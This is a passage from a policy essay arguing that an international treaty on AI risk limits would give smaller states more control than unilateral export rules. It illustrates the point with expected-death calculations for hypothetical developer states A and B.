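But other governments did not control these reversals. The United States can loosen a protective rule as easily as a restrictive one, and it has dropped the export control on model weights. If a future administration allowed a company to send a dangerous model abroad, a country that had relied on American caution would have no treaty right to object. It might invoke the no-harm rule, but it would probably have trouble finding a court with jurisdiction.

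A country's freedom to refuse also depends on its power. The EU could lose access to some products and still have a large economy and its own AI companies. A small country that refused American chips might have to choose between Chinese technology and much weaker AI. A treaty could give that country something it lacks now, such as a vote, access to test results or a share of the risk budget. But it would gain little if A and B set the limit between themselves and then asked everyone else to sign.

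The best argument against a treaty is therefore that a bad global limit could be harder to correct than a bad export rule. That is a reason for short terms, withdrawal clauses and regular reviews, but it does not show that most states currently decide how much AI risk they face.

### Exposure without imports

Suppose A's and B's laboratories each run a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000 of an event that kills a million people. If the deaths fall evenly across the world's population, a country with 1% of that population would lose an average of 4 people a year. Assume that 1 of the 4 deaths would come from its own use of foreign AI, for example in power stations, and the other 3 from accidents and attacks that began abroad.

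If the country bought no foreign AI, it would prevent 1 death a year but lose all the medical and economic benefits. A global risk limit of 1 in 10,000 would reduce the average from 4 deaths to 1 and let the country keep using the technology. If the government refused the limit, it would keep control over the smaller part of the risk and give up a chance to influence the rest.

The developer states have more control, but less than their leaders sometimes imply. With 4% of the world's people, A can expect 8 deaths a year from its own laboratories and another 8 from B's. B, with 17%, can expect 34 from each country's laboratories. If A refuses a treaty, it can still decide how much risk its own laboratories run, but B controls the half of the risk to A's people that comes from B's laboratories.
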